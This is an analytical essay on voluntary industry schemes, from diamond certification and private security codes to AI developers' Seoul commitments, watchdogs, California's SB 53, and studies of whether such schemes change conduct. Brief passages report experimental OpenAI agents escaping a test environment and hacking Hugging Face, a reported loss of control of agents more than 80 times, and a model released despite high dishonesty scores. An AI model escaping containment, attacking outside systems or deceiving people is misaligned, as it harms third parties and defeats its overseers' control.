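Diamond companies shared a reputation. Shoppers could not tell a rebel's stone from any other, so a scandal about a small share of diamonds could put people off all of them. De Beers and the industry's trade bodies backed certification in 2000, just after campaigners and the United Nations had exposed the rebels' trade. Potoski and Prakash observe that the companies with most to lose from damage to a shared reputation tend to lead in setting up an industry's scheme, as happened in chemicals and forestry. De Beers, then the largest diamond company, fits that description.

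Even if De Beers had cleaned up its own supply, it would still have suffered from the scandal over other companies' stones. A private club would have had the same weakness, because dealers outside it would have benefited from the better reputation without sharing the expense. A government-run scheme solved this by covering every exporter. It also cost most of the trade little, because conflict diamonds were defined narrowly. This is probably why the industry asked for regulation it might otherwise have resisted.

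### A Chinese version of the Seoul commitments

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese AI developers before the summit in May 2024, but only Zhipu signed. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar promises at home, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The promises came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry.

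Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the language is identical. He thinks there is a separate version because Chinese roots are important for a policy's legitimacy in China. In 2023, the Chinese government launched its own AI governance initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks.

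The domestic pledge also offered companies more benefits and was less demanding. A promise backed by the ministry could bring official goodwill and some influence over future law. The alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations had formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese text covers security testing, data protection and open-source models, whereas the Seoul text concentrates on thresholds and what a company will do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that these thresholds may have seemed too restrictive while the government was promoting AI to boost the economy. He hoped that more Chinese companies would also join the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.ai soon did.

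### Why Meta refused the EU code

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most capable models. The AI Act requires those companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, 2025). Signatories can follow the code instead of working out how to comply on their own.

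Meta declined to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). On the same day, Microsoft's president told Reuters (2025) that his company would probably sign.

Kaplan's second objection, if true, is a reasonable ground for refusing a voluntary text. His first is weaker, because refusing the code leaves Meta to interpret the act's vague wording alone. Meta had signed the looser Seoul commitments, which fits club theory, since the theory would predict that some companies accept loose terms and refuse strict ones.

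### Leaving openly or ignoring the promise

A company that no longer wants to keep a commitment often does better by staying than by leaving. No AI developer appears to have formally withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, although several have never published a safety framework and others have weakened theirs. X, by contrast, left GIFCT in 2025 and gave a reason.

Suppose a company earns $600,000 a year from membership, spends $1 million a year if it keeps its promise, and would lose $3 million if exposed for breaking it. If it keeps the promise, it loses $400,000 a year. If it leaves openly, it breaks even. If it stays and breaks the promise, with a 5% chance of exposure each year, it gains an average of $450,000 a year. Leaving becomes the better choice only when the chance of exposure rises above 20%, so a company that nobody checks has no financial reason to resign.

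Even certified companies can neglect their promises if the checks are weak. From February to September 2018, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt monitored the websites of the 16 companies that ICoCA had certified to the standards for land-based security. They looked for information that the standards require companies to publish, such as a human rights policy and a complaints procedure for outsiders. None of the 16 met every requirement, and one met none. Two had no complaints procedure that outsiders could find, and another company's link to its procedure was broken for at least eight months. Some companies had removed human rights policies they had previously published.

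Anyone with an internet connection could have spotted these failures, but the companies still had their certificates. ICoCA largely accepted the outside auditors' findings, and at that time it had never suspended a company for breaking the Code. A missing web page does not, however, prove that a company's guards behaved worse.

### Many members or demanding terms

A scheme's total effect is the number of members multiplied by the average change it causes in each. If 700 companies sign a pledge and each prevents one injury every ten years as a result, the pledge prevents 70 injuries a year. To match that, an audited association with 100 members would have to prevent seven injuries per member every ten years. Injuries that careful members would have prevented anyway do not count, so an association full of companies like Merrin may achieve less than its reputation suggests.

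There is a case for starting with a loose scheme. *The strength of weakness* (Green, 2015) defends climate "pseudo-clubs", which are easy to join and impose few sanctions. They attract many members and can solve technical problems that stricter schemes must solve first, such as how to measure greenhouse gas emissions. AI was in a similar position in 2024, when developers had no agreed way to measure severe risks. But a loose scheme should be tightened over time, because careless companies can use their membership to look responsible.

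Bigger rewards do not always attract more companies to a demanding scheme. Nash reports in *Government Clubs* that the American government programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members. Coglianese and Nash give the example of the international environmental standard ISO 14001, which had about ten times as many American members as the EPA's Performance Track, although the requirements were similar and Performance Track offered bigger rewards. An agency that relaxes its rules for members probably has to screen them carefully, which may deter companies from joining.

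Deadlines let companies join before they meet the standard, but they work only if the organisers are willing to lose companies that miss them. ICoCA made its deadline easier to enforce by letting companies that missed it become affiliates, so the board did not have to expel them or pretend they had passed. A lower tier like this suits small companies that need time or money to improve. But if clients don't distinguish affiliates from certified members, companies can also use it to look compliant without meeting the standard. ICoCA denies affiliates a vote, which gives them only a small reason to move up.

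Client pressure is the most useful of these remedies because it makes membership more valuable without making the terms easier. But it depends on clients wanting better conduct, as oil companies in Iraq did when they asked guards for certificates. The Pentagon, by contrast, asked AI developers to drop their limits.

Designers also have to reassure companies and customers about later changes to a scheme. Potoski and Prakash note that companies fear a scheme will raise its demands once it is hard to leave, while customers fear it will quietly lower them. A timetable published at the start, which only a large majority of members could change, would address both fears. The Seoul organisers could have asked for frameworks in the first year and outside audits in the third. Some companies might then have refused to sign, but it would have been clear in 2024 which ones objected to an audit.

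## Relying on outside watchdogs to find breaches

A company that quietly breaks its promise has no financial reason to leave a scheme unless somebody is likely to catch it. The Seoul commitments and the Christchurch Call have no inspectors, and ICoCA has very few. Campaign groups, researchers and journalists do some of the checking, but they can't enter a site, demand a document or fine anyone.

These watchdogs compare what a company promised with what it did, publish the differences, and try to get the evidence to someone who can act on it, such as a client, parliament, regulator or court. Tarn, which has a $10 million embassy contract, no longer profits from cheating once the chance of discovery passes 20%. A campaign group that interviews former guards might raise that chance from 10% to 25%. But the group changes only the chance of discovery, so Tarn loses nothing if the client reads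 the report and keeps the company on.

### Staying in the Kimberley Process or leaving it

Watchdogs had their greatest success with diamonds. Global Witness exposed the rebels' trade in 1998, played a key part in setting up the Kimberley Process and became an official observer in 2003, according to Global Witness (2011). Partnership Africa Canada, later renamed IMPACT, was another founding member. In 2007 the campaigners formed the Civil Society Coalition to raise concerns together (Kabba 2017, *Sierra Leone*). Observers can join review teams and read the full reports, but they have no veto.

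The founders of the Kimberley Process left one after another. Ian Smillie, who had led Partnership Africa Canada's work on diamonds, stopped participating in June 2009 (Global Witness (2009)). Global Witness withdrew on 5 December 2011, citing failures in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Rights watchdog quits post*, 2011). The immediate cause was the decision to certify diamonds from Marange, Campbell writes in *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process*. Eli Izhakoff, then president of the World Diamond Council, replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged" (Mines and Communities, *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*). Global Witness still planned to work with the Coalition's members.

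IMPACT also left the Kimberley Process on 14 December 2017, at the end of a plenary in Brisbane where participants were meant to adopt reforms. In its speech, IMPACT (2017) complained that the Process had always welcomed and debated its calls for change but never made meaningful changes. According to Rapaport's *Non-Profit Quits Kimberley Process*, it wanted better evidence of where stones came from and a definition of conflict diamonds that included abuses by governments and private security firms. It also thought the certificate gave shoppers "false confidence". Sanderson (2018) reported in *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO* that IMPACT's departure left only one international campaign group in the Process.

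Neither departure produced the reform. Participants still have not agreed on a wider definition.

The groups that stayed did not get a broader definition either. In 2018 the Coalition, the World Diamond Council and Canada jointly proposed one that covered widespread violence and forced labour. According to IPIS, participants spent hours arguing over whether the Process should discuss such matters at all. The Coalition did welcome a smaller gain at that meeting, a decision to split the public statistics between industrial mines and small-scale diggers. This helps outsiders look for smuggling, because foreign stones are likely to be recorded as diggers' output, where a sudden jump is easier to see than in a national total.

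Attending meetings also let the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition correct an official account. A meeting in Dubai in May 2025 closed with talk of a "breakthrough" on the definition of conflict diamonds. In *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*, the Coalition replied that it was unclear where any breakthrough had occurred. Participants failed to agree on a definition that November.

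There is little sign that having a seat in the Kimberley Process has made the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition too polite. In its closing speech in 2025, the Coalition called the Process "broken", and *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* describes its concerns as similar to those that IMPACT was raising from outside. The seat is not secure, however. In the same speech, the Coalition complained that some participants were trying to limit its input and reduce its oversight role.

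It probably helps to have some watchdog groups inside a certification scheme and others outside it. Groups inside can read the review reports, while groups outside avoid endorsing the certificate and can tell shoppers not to trust it. In 2018 IMPACT and other groups pressed diamond companies directly to clean up their supply chains, according to Amnesty International's *Diamond industry fails to clean up its act*.

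### Seats in ICoCA and advisers to the Christchurch Call

Civil society groups have more formal power in ICoCA than in the Kimberley Process. Their directors take part in board decisions and can block a decision by staying away. But the directors cannot suspend a company by themselves, and civil society members have no right to enter a site. ICoCA gave its full report on North Mara only to SGA and Barrick, so a member group that doubted the public summary would have had little evidence to check it against.

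The advisers to the Christchurch Call have less power. They can make recommendations, and even the Call's secretariat could do little more when X refused to remove footage of the Sydney stabbing worldwide. Outsiders also advise GIFCT and attend its debriefings after attacks, but they cannot search its hash database to check whether it is catching journalism.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

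On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free. It said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a *model card*, which describes how a developer built and tested a model.

Reporters soon asked why Google had not published a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model.

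Google published a six-page model card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. These dates come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that organised a protest against Google on 30 June. Google made its promises in several texts, and the case that it broke them is stronger under some than others.

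| Promise | What it asked for | What Google did | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A report on each major release more powerful than existing models, including safety tests and limitations | Published a card 22 days after release | Arguable, because the promise sets no date |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023, repeated at Seoul | Public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Published the same card, then a longer report in June | Arguable, for the same reason |
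| Seoul commitment I | A risk assessment before deployment | Said it had tested the model before release | No evidence of one |
| Seoul commitment VIII | An explanation of how outsiders help assess risks, if they do | Named no outside tester for five months | The best case for one, though the text does not require an explanation for each model |

PauseAI accuses Google of explicitly violating commitment VIII, but of breaking only the "spirit" of commitment I. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse under any of these texts, because the public could already use it.

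In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. These were good requests because they would have closed the gaps that left room to dispute the breaches.

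Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (AISI is the British institute). The campaign had thus obtained an answer that Google withheld in April. Nolan reported no promise about the timetable or the definition of deployment, and lawmakers cannot compel one by signing a letter.

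Google's later record is mixed. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro before its release, which is plausible but which only Google can confirm.

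### Grading the Seoul signatories

The Midas Project, an American non-profit watchdog, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether each of the sixteen original signatories had published a policy covering every component of the promise by 10 February 2025. It also graded the quality of each policy and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out.

The Midas Project (2025) published its tracker's results nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil at least one component, and it gave six companies an F. Anthropic ranked first with a B-, and later also ranked first, with similarly modest marks, in assessments by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague.

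METR's list a month later also showed six of the sixteen without a full framework, so the number of Fs is believable. The other grades depend more on judgement, because a single letter combines the fact of whether a company has published a policy with an opinion about whether its thresholds are precise enough. The grades also had limited effect on the companies that had done least, and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026.

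Watchdogs can make a stronger case when a company commits to a numerical limit, because a breach of a vague promise, such as to "consider honesty", is hard to prove. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test, Gallagher reports. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

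### How California's law changed the complaint

Until 2026, a watchdog that caught an AI developer breaking its own framework could appeal only to the company or the public. California's SB 53 then made such a breach punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, and the Midas Project soon tested what difference the law made.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework requires safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive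 way to measure that ability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a lawyer at Encode, another advocacy group, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

OpenAI's defence has some merit, but it is weak because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous should clarify it before releasing a model, not in the safety report that comes with it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public outcome appears to have followed.

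The watchdog's second allegation, in September, needed less interpretation. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new law. Under it, the company assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The safety reports for GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

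OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had to publish them, but it did not offer that explanation to Fortune.

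If all three allegations succeeded, the fines could reach $3 million, while Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. More significantly, a watchdog's complaint can now reach an official who can demand evidence. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

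Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No watchdog could have found such a figure in published safety reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports since the Hugging Face attack and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

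The suit grew out of the attack, not the missing risk tiers, and the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The suit therefore does not vindicate the Midas Project, although SB 53 may still come up because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

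The law may also have given watchdogs less to work with. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The voluntary policy is more detailed, but nobody can enforce it. Companies may promise less when they can be fined for breaking a promise, and this is better evidence of that than the vague wording of older frameworks.

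### Costs, mistakes and famous companies

Companies in litigation can also subpoena outside watchdogs. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, which had both supported SB 53. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others. OpenAI also asked about both groups' funders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence and looking for links to competitors.

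Asking who funds a watchdog is fair in principle, because a rival could pay it to attack one company and ignore others. Watchdogs can answer by publishing a list of their donors. But handing over years of messages takes up a small organisation's time, adds legal fees and may frighten off company employees who would otherwise talk to it.

Local monitors and witnesses risk much more than an international group, because they still live beside the mine after the group publishes its findings and leaves. Coumans kept her witnesses near the North Mara mine anonymous for their safety, but this also makes their accounts harder for a company, a court or ICoCA to check.

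Watchdogs and reporters also make mistakes. PauseAI wrote that Google's first safety report came "almost a month" after the release, although its own timeline shows 22 days. Fortune's article on the lawmakers' letter placed the Seoul summit in February 2024 instead of May. After publishing its first story about SB 53, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to show that the company disputed the claim. None of these errors changes the substance, but a company that faces a false accusation has no hearing where it can answer. A watchdog can reduce the risk by sending the company its findings before publication and printing the reply.

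Watchdogs also tend to focus on well-known companies. Google's documents are online, reporters follow its releases, and 60 lawmakers signed a letter about it. Six other Seoul signatories, including Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, still had no safety framework at the end of 2025. A company that publishes a poor report can attract more criticism than one that publishes nothing, because critics can quote the report.

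## Telling changed conduct from an improved reputation

A watchdog can show that a particular company broke a promise, but not whether a scheme makes its members behave better overall. Some critics think the schemes make things worse, arguing that certification gives companies a respectable name without changing what they do.

### The laundering argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Buyers read more into a label than anyone has checked.
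2. They cannot tell careful members from careless ones.
3. Campaigners, customers and governments therefore put less pressure on the industry.
4. The harm continues behind the label.

The evidence for the first step is good. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 schemes that companies run with civil society groups and sometimes governments, including the private security Code. More than three-quarters used words like "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their names or mission statements. But only one of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required companies to pay workers a living wage by a set date. Certified coffee or palm oil could involve abuses after the first stage of production, such as during washing or packaging. A Kimberley certificate for a mixed parcel need not name the countries the stones came from.

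Defenders reply that a standard can be narrow without being dishonest. Bennett Freeman led the development of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a scheme for oil and mining companies. In *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, he wrote that the founders of four such schemes never meant them to be more than "an initial baseline from which to hold companies accountable". But he conceded that people think one of the four, the Global Network Initiative, protects free expression and privacy online in general. The initiative mainly covers how companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance. Most buyers see only a scheme's name, so its founders' modest intentions do not help them much.

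King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike. When companies respond to criticism in their own ways, outsiders can learn from the differences. Polls by the American chemical industry found that the public did not distinguish one company from another, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant.

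A professional buyer can judge a company's conduct better than the public can, because an embassy can ask for an audit report before it hires guards. King and Lenox could also tell clean plants from dirty ones, using the emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. The second step is therefore weaker where buyers have data from outside the scheme. But King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

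The third step is the least certain. MSI Integrity found that at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights mentioned voluntary schemes. This shows that governments take the schemes seriously, but not that they would otherwise have passed laws. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that 84% of its members had introduced rules related to due diligence, such as laws on sustainability reporting. California also legally required the safety frameworks that AI developers had promised at Seoul. Voluntary schemes may have delayed some of these laws but did not prevent them.

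Even a weak scheme can produce data, contacts and a standard by which to judge its members. Kimberley statistics help outsiders look for smuggling, and the Seoul text gave British lawmakers specific commitments to cite when criticizing Google. MSI Integrity accepts that these schemes are useful for learning and building trust. But a forum could collect statistics and introduce officials to companies without certifying anyone. Fewer companies might take part if they had nothing to show their customers, so certification may be needed to attract them. Whether that justifies certification depends on the fourth step, which requires measurement.

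### How to measure an effect

An evaluation needs a baseline, a comparison group and an outcome other than paperwork. The chemical industry's own figures have a baseline but no comparison group. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports a 45% cut in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 14% cut in greenhouse gas intensity. Companies outside the programme may have made the same cuts.

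Suppose half the security companies in a country join an association. Before it starts, the future members injure 20 bystanders a year per 1,000 guards, and the other companies injure 16. Three years later, the rate is 14 for members and 12 for the others. The association could advertise a fall of six, but the other companies' rate fell by four without joining, so the best estimate of the association's effect is a reduction of two. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

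The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the association. This assumption is risky because companies choose whether to join. Some join because they already plan to improve, and others because they expect a scandal. Researchers can match each member with similar non-members, but matching does not remove differences they cannot observe. They can also look for an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its conduct. Such variables are rare, and researchers often disagree about whether a given one qualifies.

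The findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. If the association makes members report every injury, recorded injuries may rise while the actual number falls. If researchers count human rights policies, they will find more among members, who had to write one to join.

### Responsible Care

American chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, partly because a disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the trade association had never expelled a company for falling short.

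Economists have studied the programme unusually closely. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined emissions, as King and Lenox had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) later tested whether that helped.

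| Study | Sample | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Whether members cut toxic emissions faster | They did not, and may have been slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Effect of membership on pollution | 15.9% more than at comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Effect of membership on accidents | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 fewer by another method |
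| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of outside certification on emissions | None discernible on average |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of outside certification on accidents | None statistically significant |

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. This correlation gives no support to the idea that the programme sped up improvement, but it does not establish that the programme slowed it down.

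The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so comparing members with their own past would have made Responsible Care look very successful. But after the programme began, members kept improving at their old pace, while non-members improved faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders may have turned their attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme moved pressure from members to non-members, which is close to the third step of the laundering argument.

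The 15.9% increase is a causal estimate. One of its instruments was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This helps because those companies did not join for the sake of the programme. But long-standing members may differ from other companies in ways that also affect pollution, and the estimate assumes that they do not.

The accident study used similar methods on plants over the same years and found the opposite. Its larger estimate is that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%. Its estimate from matching is less than a quarter of that size, but still an improvement. One possible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while steady emissions mostly harm other people. If so, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest. Studying only pollution or only accidents would therefore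 have given a misleading picture of the programme as a whole.

Outside certification may do less to fix a weak scheme than reformers often assume. An early draft by Vidovic and colleagues reported that members began to pollute less than non-members once outside checks began, and other researchers cited it as evidence that monitoring works. The published version found no such effect on average. There may be an effect too small to detect, but a large one is unlikely.

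King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use outside checkers, but also rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. An audit may change little if nobody acts on the result.

### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter supporting the Compact's principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must report on their progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009 a company could go four years without sending one before the Compact removed it.

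*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 were members of the UN Global Compact. It used ratings sold to investors, which list each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Most strengths, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, are cheap to acquire. Concerns, which include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses, cost more to fix. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns listed for a company reflected its actual pollution, but the listed strengths did not.

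After joining, members gained about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to other companies. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap steps and avoided expensive ones. The pattern held when they compared members only with companies of similar size and profit in the same sector.

Berliner and Prakash designed the study to find a causal effect, but its evidence that joining makes conduct worse is weak. One of the labour concerns covers "major recent controversies", and membership might attract critics, so a company's rating could worsen even if its conduct did not. They tested for this and found no sign that raters scrutinised members' concerns more closely, though they had to infer this scrutiny from the ratings themselves. Their instrumental variables were the numbers of members in a company's sector, at home and abroad. A wave of criticism aimed at one industry could push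 its companies to join and also add to their concerns, in which case the estimates would wrongly attribute those added concerns to joining. Still, none of their 14 models showed concerns falling, which is hard to reconcile with the Compact's claim that dialogue and learning improve conduct.

### Diamonds and battles

The strongest evidence against the laundering argument comes from the Kimberley Process, despite its poor reputation among campaigners. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) divides Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. In 689 of them, rivers could have carried diamonds down from the rock where they formed, so that people could dig for them with simple tools. The study uses this geological measure instead of a map of actual mines because fighting affects where people dig.

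Between 1997 and 2000, armed groups fought at least one battle in 8.6% of the diamond squares in an average year, compared with 3.6% of the others. From 2002 to 2005, the share of diamond squares with a battle fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the others, or about 38 fewer squares each year. That relative fall grew slightly over the next eight years. Diamond and other squares had followed similar trends before 2002, as the method requires.

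The end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002 could explain the result. When Binzel and colleagues left out both countries, the early effect shrank by about half and was only weakly significant. The effect from 2006 onwards was firmer, at 4.0 to 4.5 points. They also checked squares suitable for small-scale gold mining, which the Kimberley rules do not cover, and found no similar change. A general improvement in African mining areas is therefore less likely to explain the result.

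Some doubts remain. Rebels often held diamond fields, so any peace deal would have reduced fighting there more than elsewhere, with or without certificates. The study also treats 2002 as the first year of the scheme, although it formally began in January 2003. Participants had agreed in March 2002 that countries able to issue certificates should start at once, but it is unclear how much could have changed so quickly. If some armed groups moved to places without diamonds, their move would also appear in the comparison as a reduction in conflict. Fighting in the other squares increased from the mid-to-late 2000s, though Binzel and colleagues think unrelated causes may explain this.

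Despite these doubts, the scheme probably reduced fighting, though perhaps by less than the headline figure. This is surprising given how rarely participants have punished one another. Binzel and colleagues cite research on Sierra Leone suggesting that strict enforcement may matter less than whether governments keep rebels from profiting from the legal trade. Governments had their own reason to do this, because the rebels were trying to overthrow them.

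The study counts only battles between organised armed groups, so it tests the scheme against the narrow harm that participants chose to address. It would not count soldiers shooting unarmed miners, as happened in Zimbabwe. In a 2019 statement published by IPIS, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained that certificates gave "no guarantees" that a diamond was free of bloodshed. The coalition was talking about a wider set of abuses, so its complaint and the study's finding can both be true. The laundering argument still applies for a shopper who worries about violence by governments.

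### The missing study of security companies

No published study appears to compare abuses by certified and uncertified security companies. ICoCA's complaint figures do not allow this comparison, because they mostly concern its own members and depend on who knows how to complain. A single field review, like the one at North Mara, has no baseline and no comparison site.

A good study of whether ICoCA membership reduces harm would be possible in southern Iraq, where oil companies began to require it from their guard companies, presumably at different times. A researcher could compare injuries around each site before and after the requirement, using sites without one as the comparison group. Because the clients decided when the requirement began, the results would be less skewed by careful guard companies choosing to join. Hospital records or compensation claims would be better evidence than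 the companies' own incident reports. Without such a study, a client has sensible reasons to prefer a certified company, such as its written rules on opening fire, but no measurements showing that certified companies cause less harm.

Private security is typical. Of the 20 oldest schemes that MSI Integrity examined, only five had directly measured their effects on workers or communities in the previous five years. Others pointed to the number of factories audited or countries covered. MSI Integrity concluded that the whole "grand experiment" had failed. That goes further than its evidence, which mainly concerns the schemes' rules and procedures. A scheme that never measured its effect may still have had one. Freeman argues that it is hard to prove that a company did *not* violate someone's rights, which is true of any single case. Effects can still be estimated across many cases, as Binzel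 and colleagues did for battles that did not happen. It is therefore reasonable to expect an organisation that advertises its impact to try to measure it.

### Counting what companies publish

Two recent surveys compare promises with practice on a larger scale, but neither can show what effect the promises had. The OECD examined public information from the world's 10,000 largest listed companies and found that 69% had policies and management systems for responsible conduct. Half reported using social or environmental criteria to choose suppliers, but fewer than 20% reported evaluating the risks their suppliers posed. Only 7% built social policies into their purchasing, and 3% disclosed any improvement in health and safety in their supply chains.

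The drop from 69% to 3% fits the laundering argument, but some of it may reflect companies that made improvements, such as making a supplier's factory safer, without publishing them. The survey also does not show how these companies would have behaved without their policies.

The AI study has the same limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

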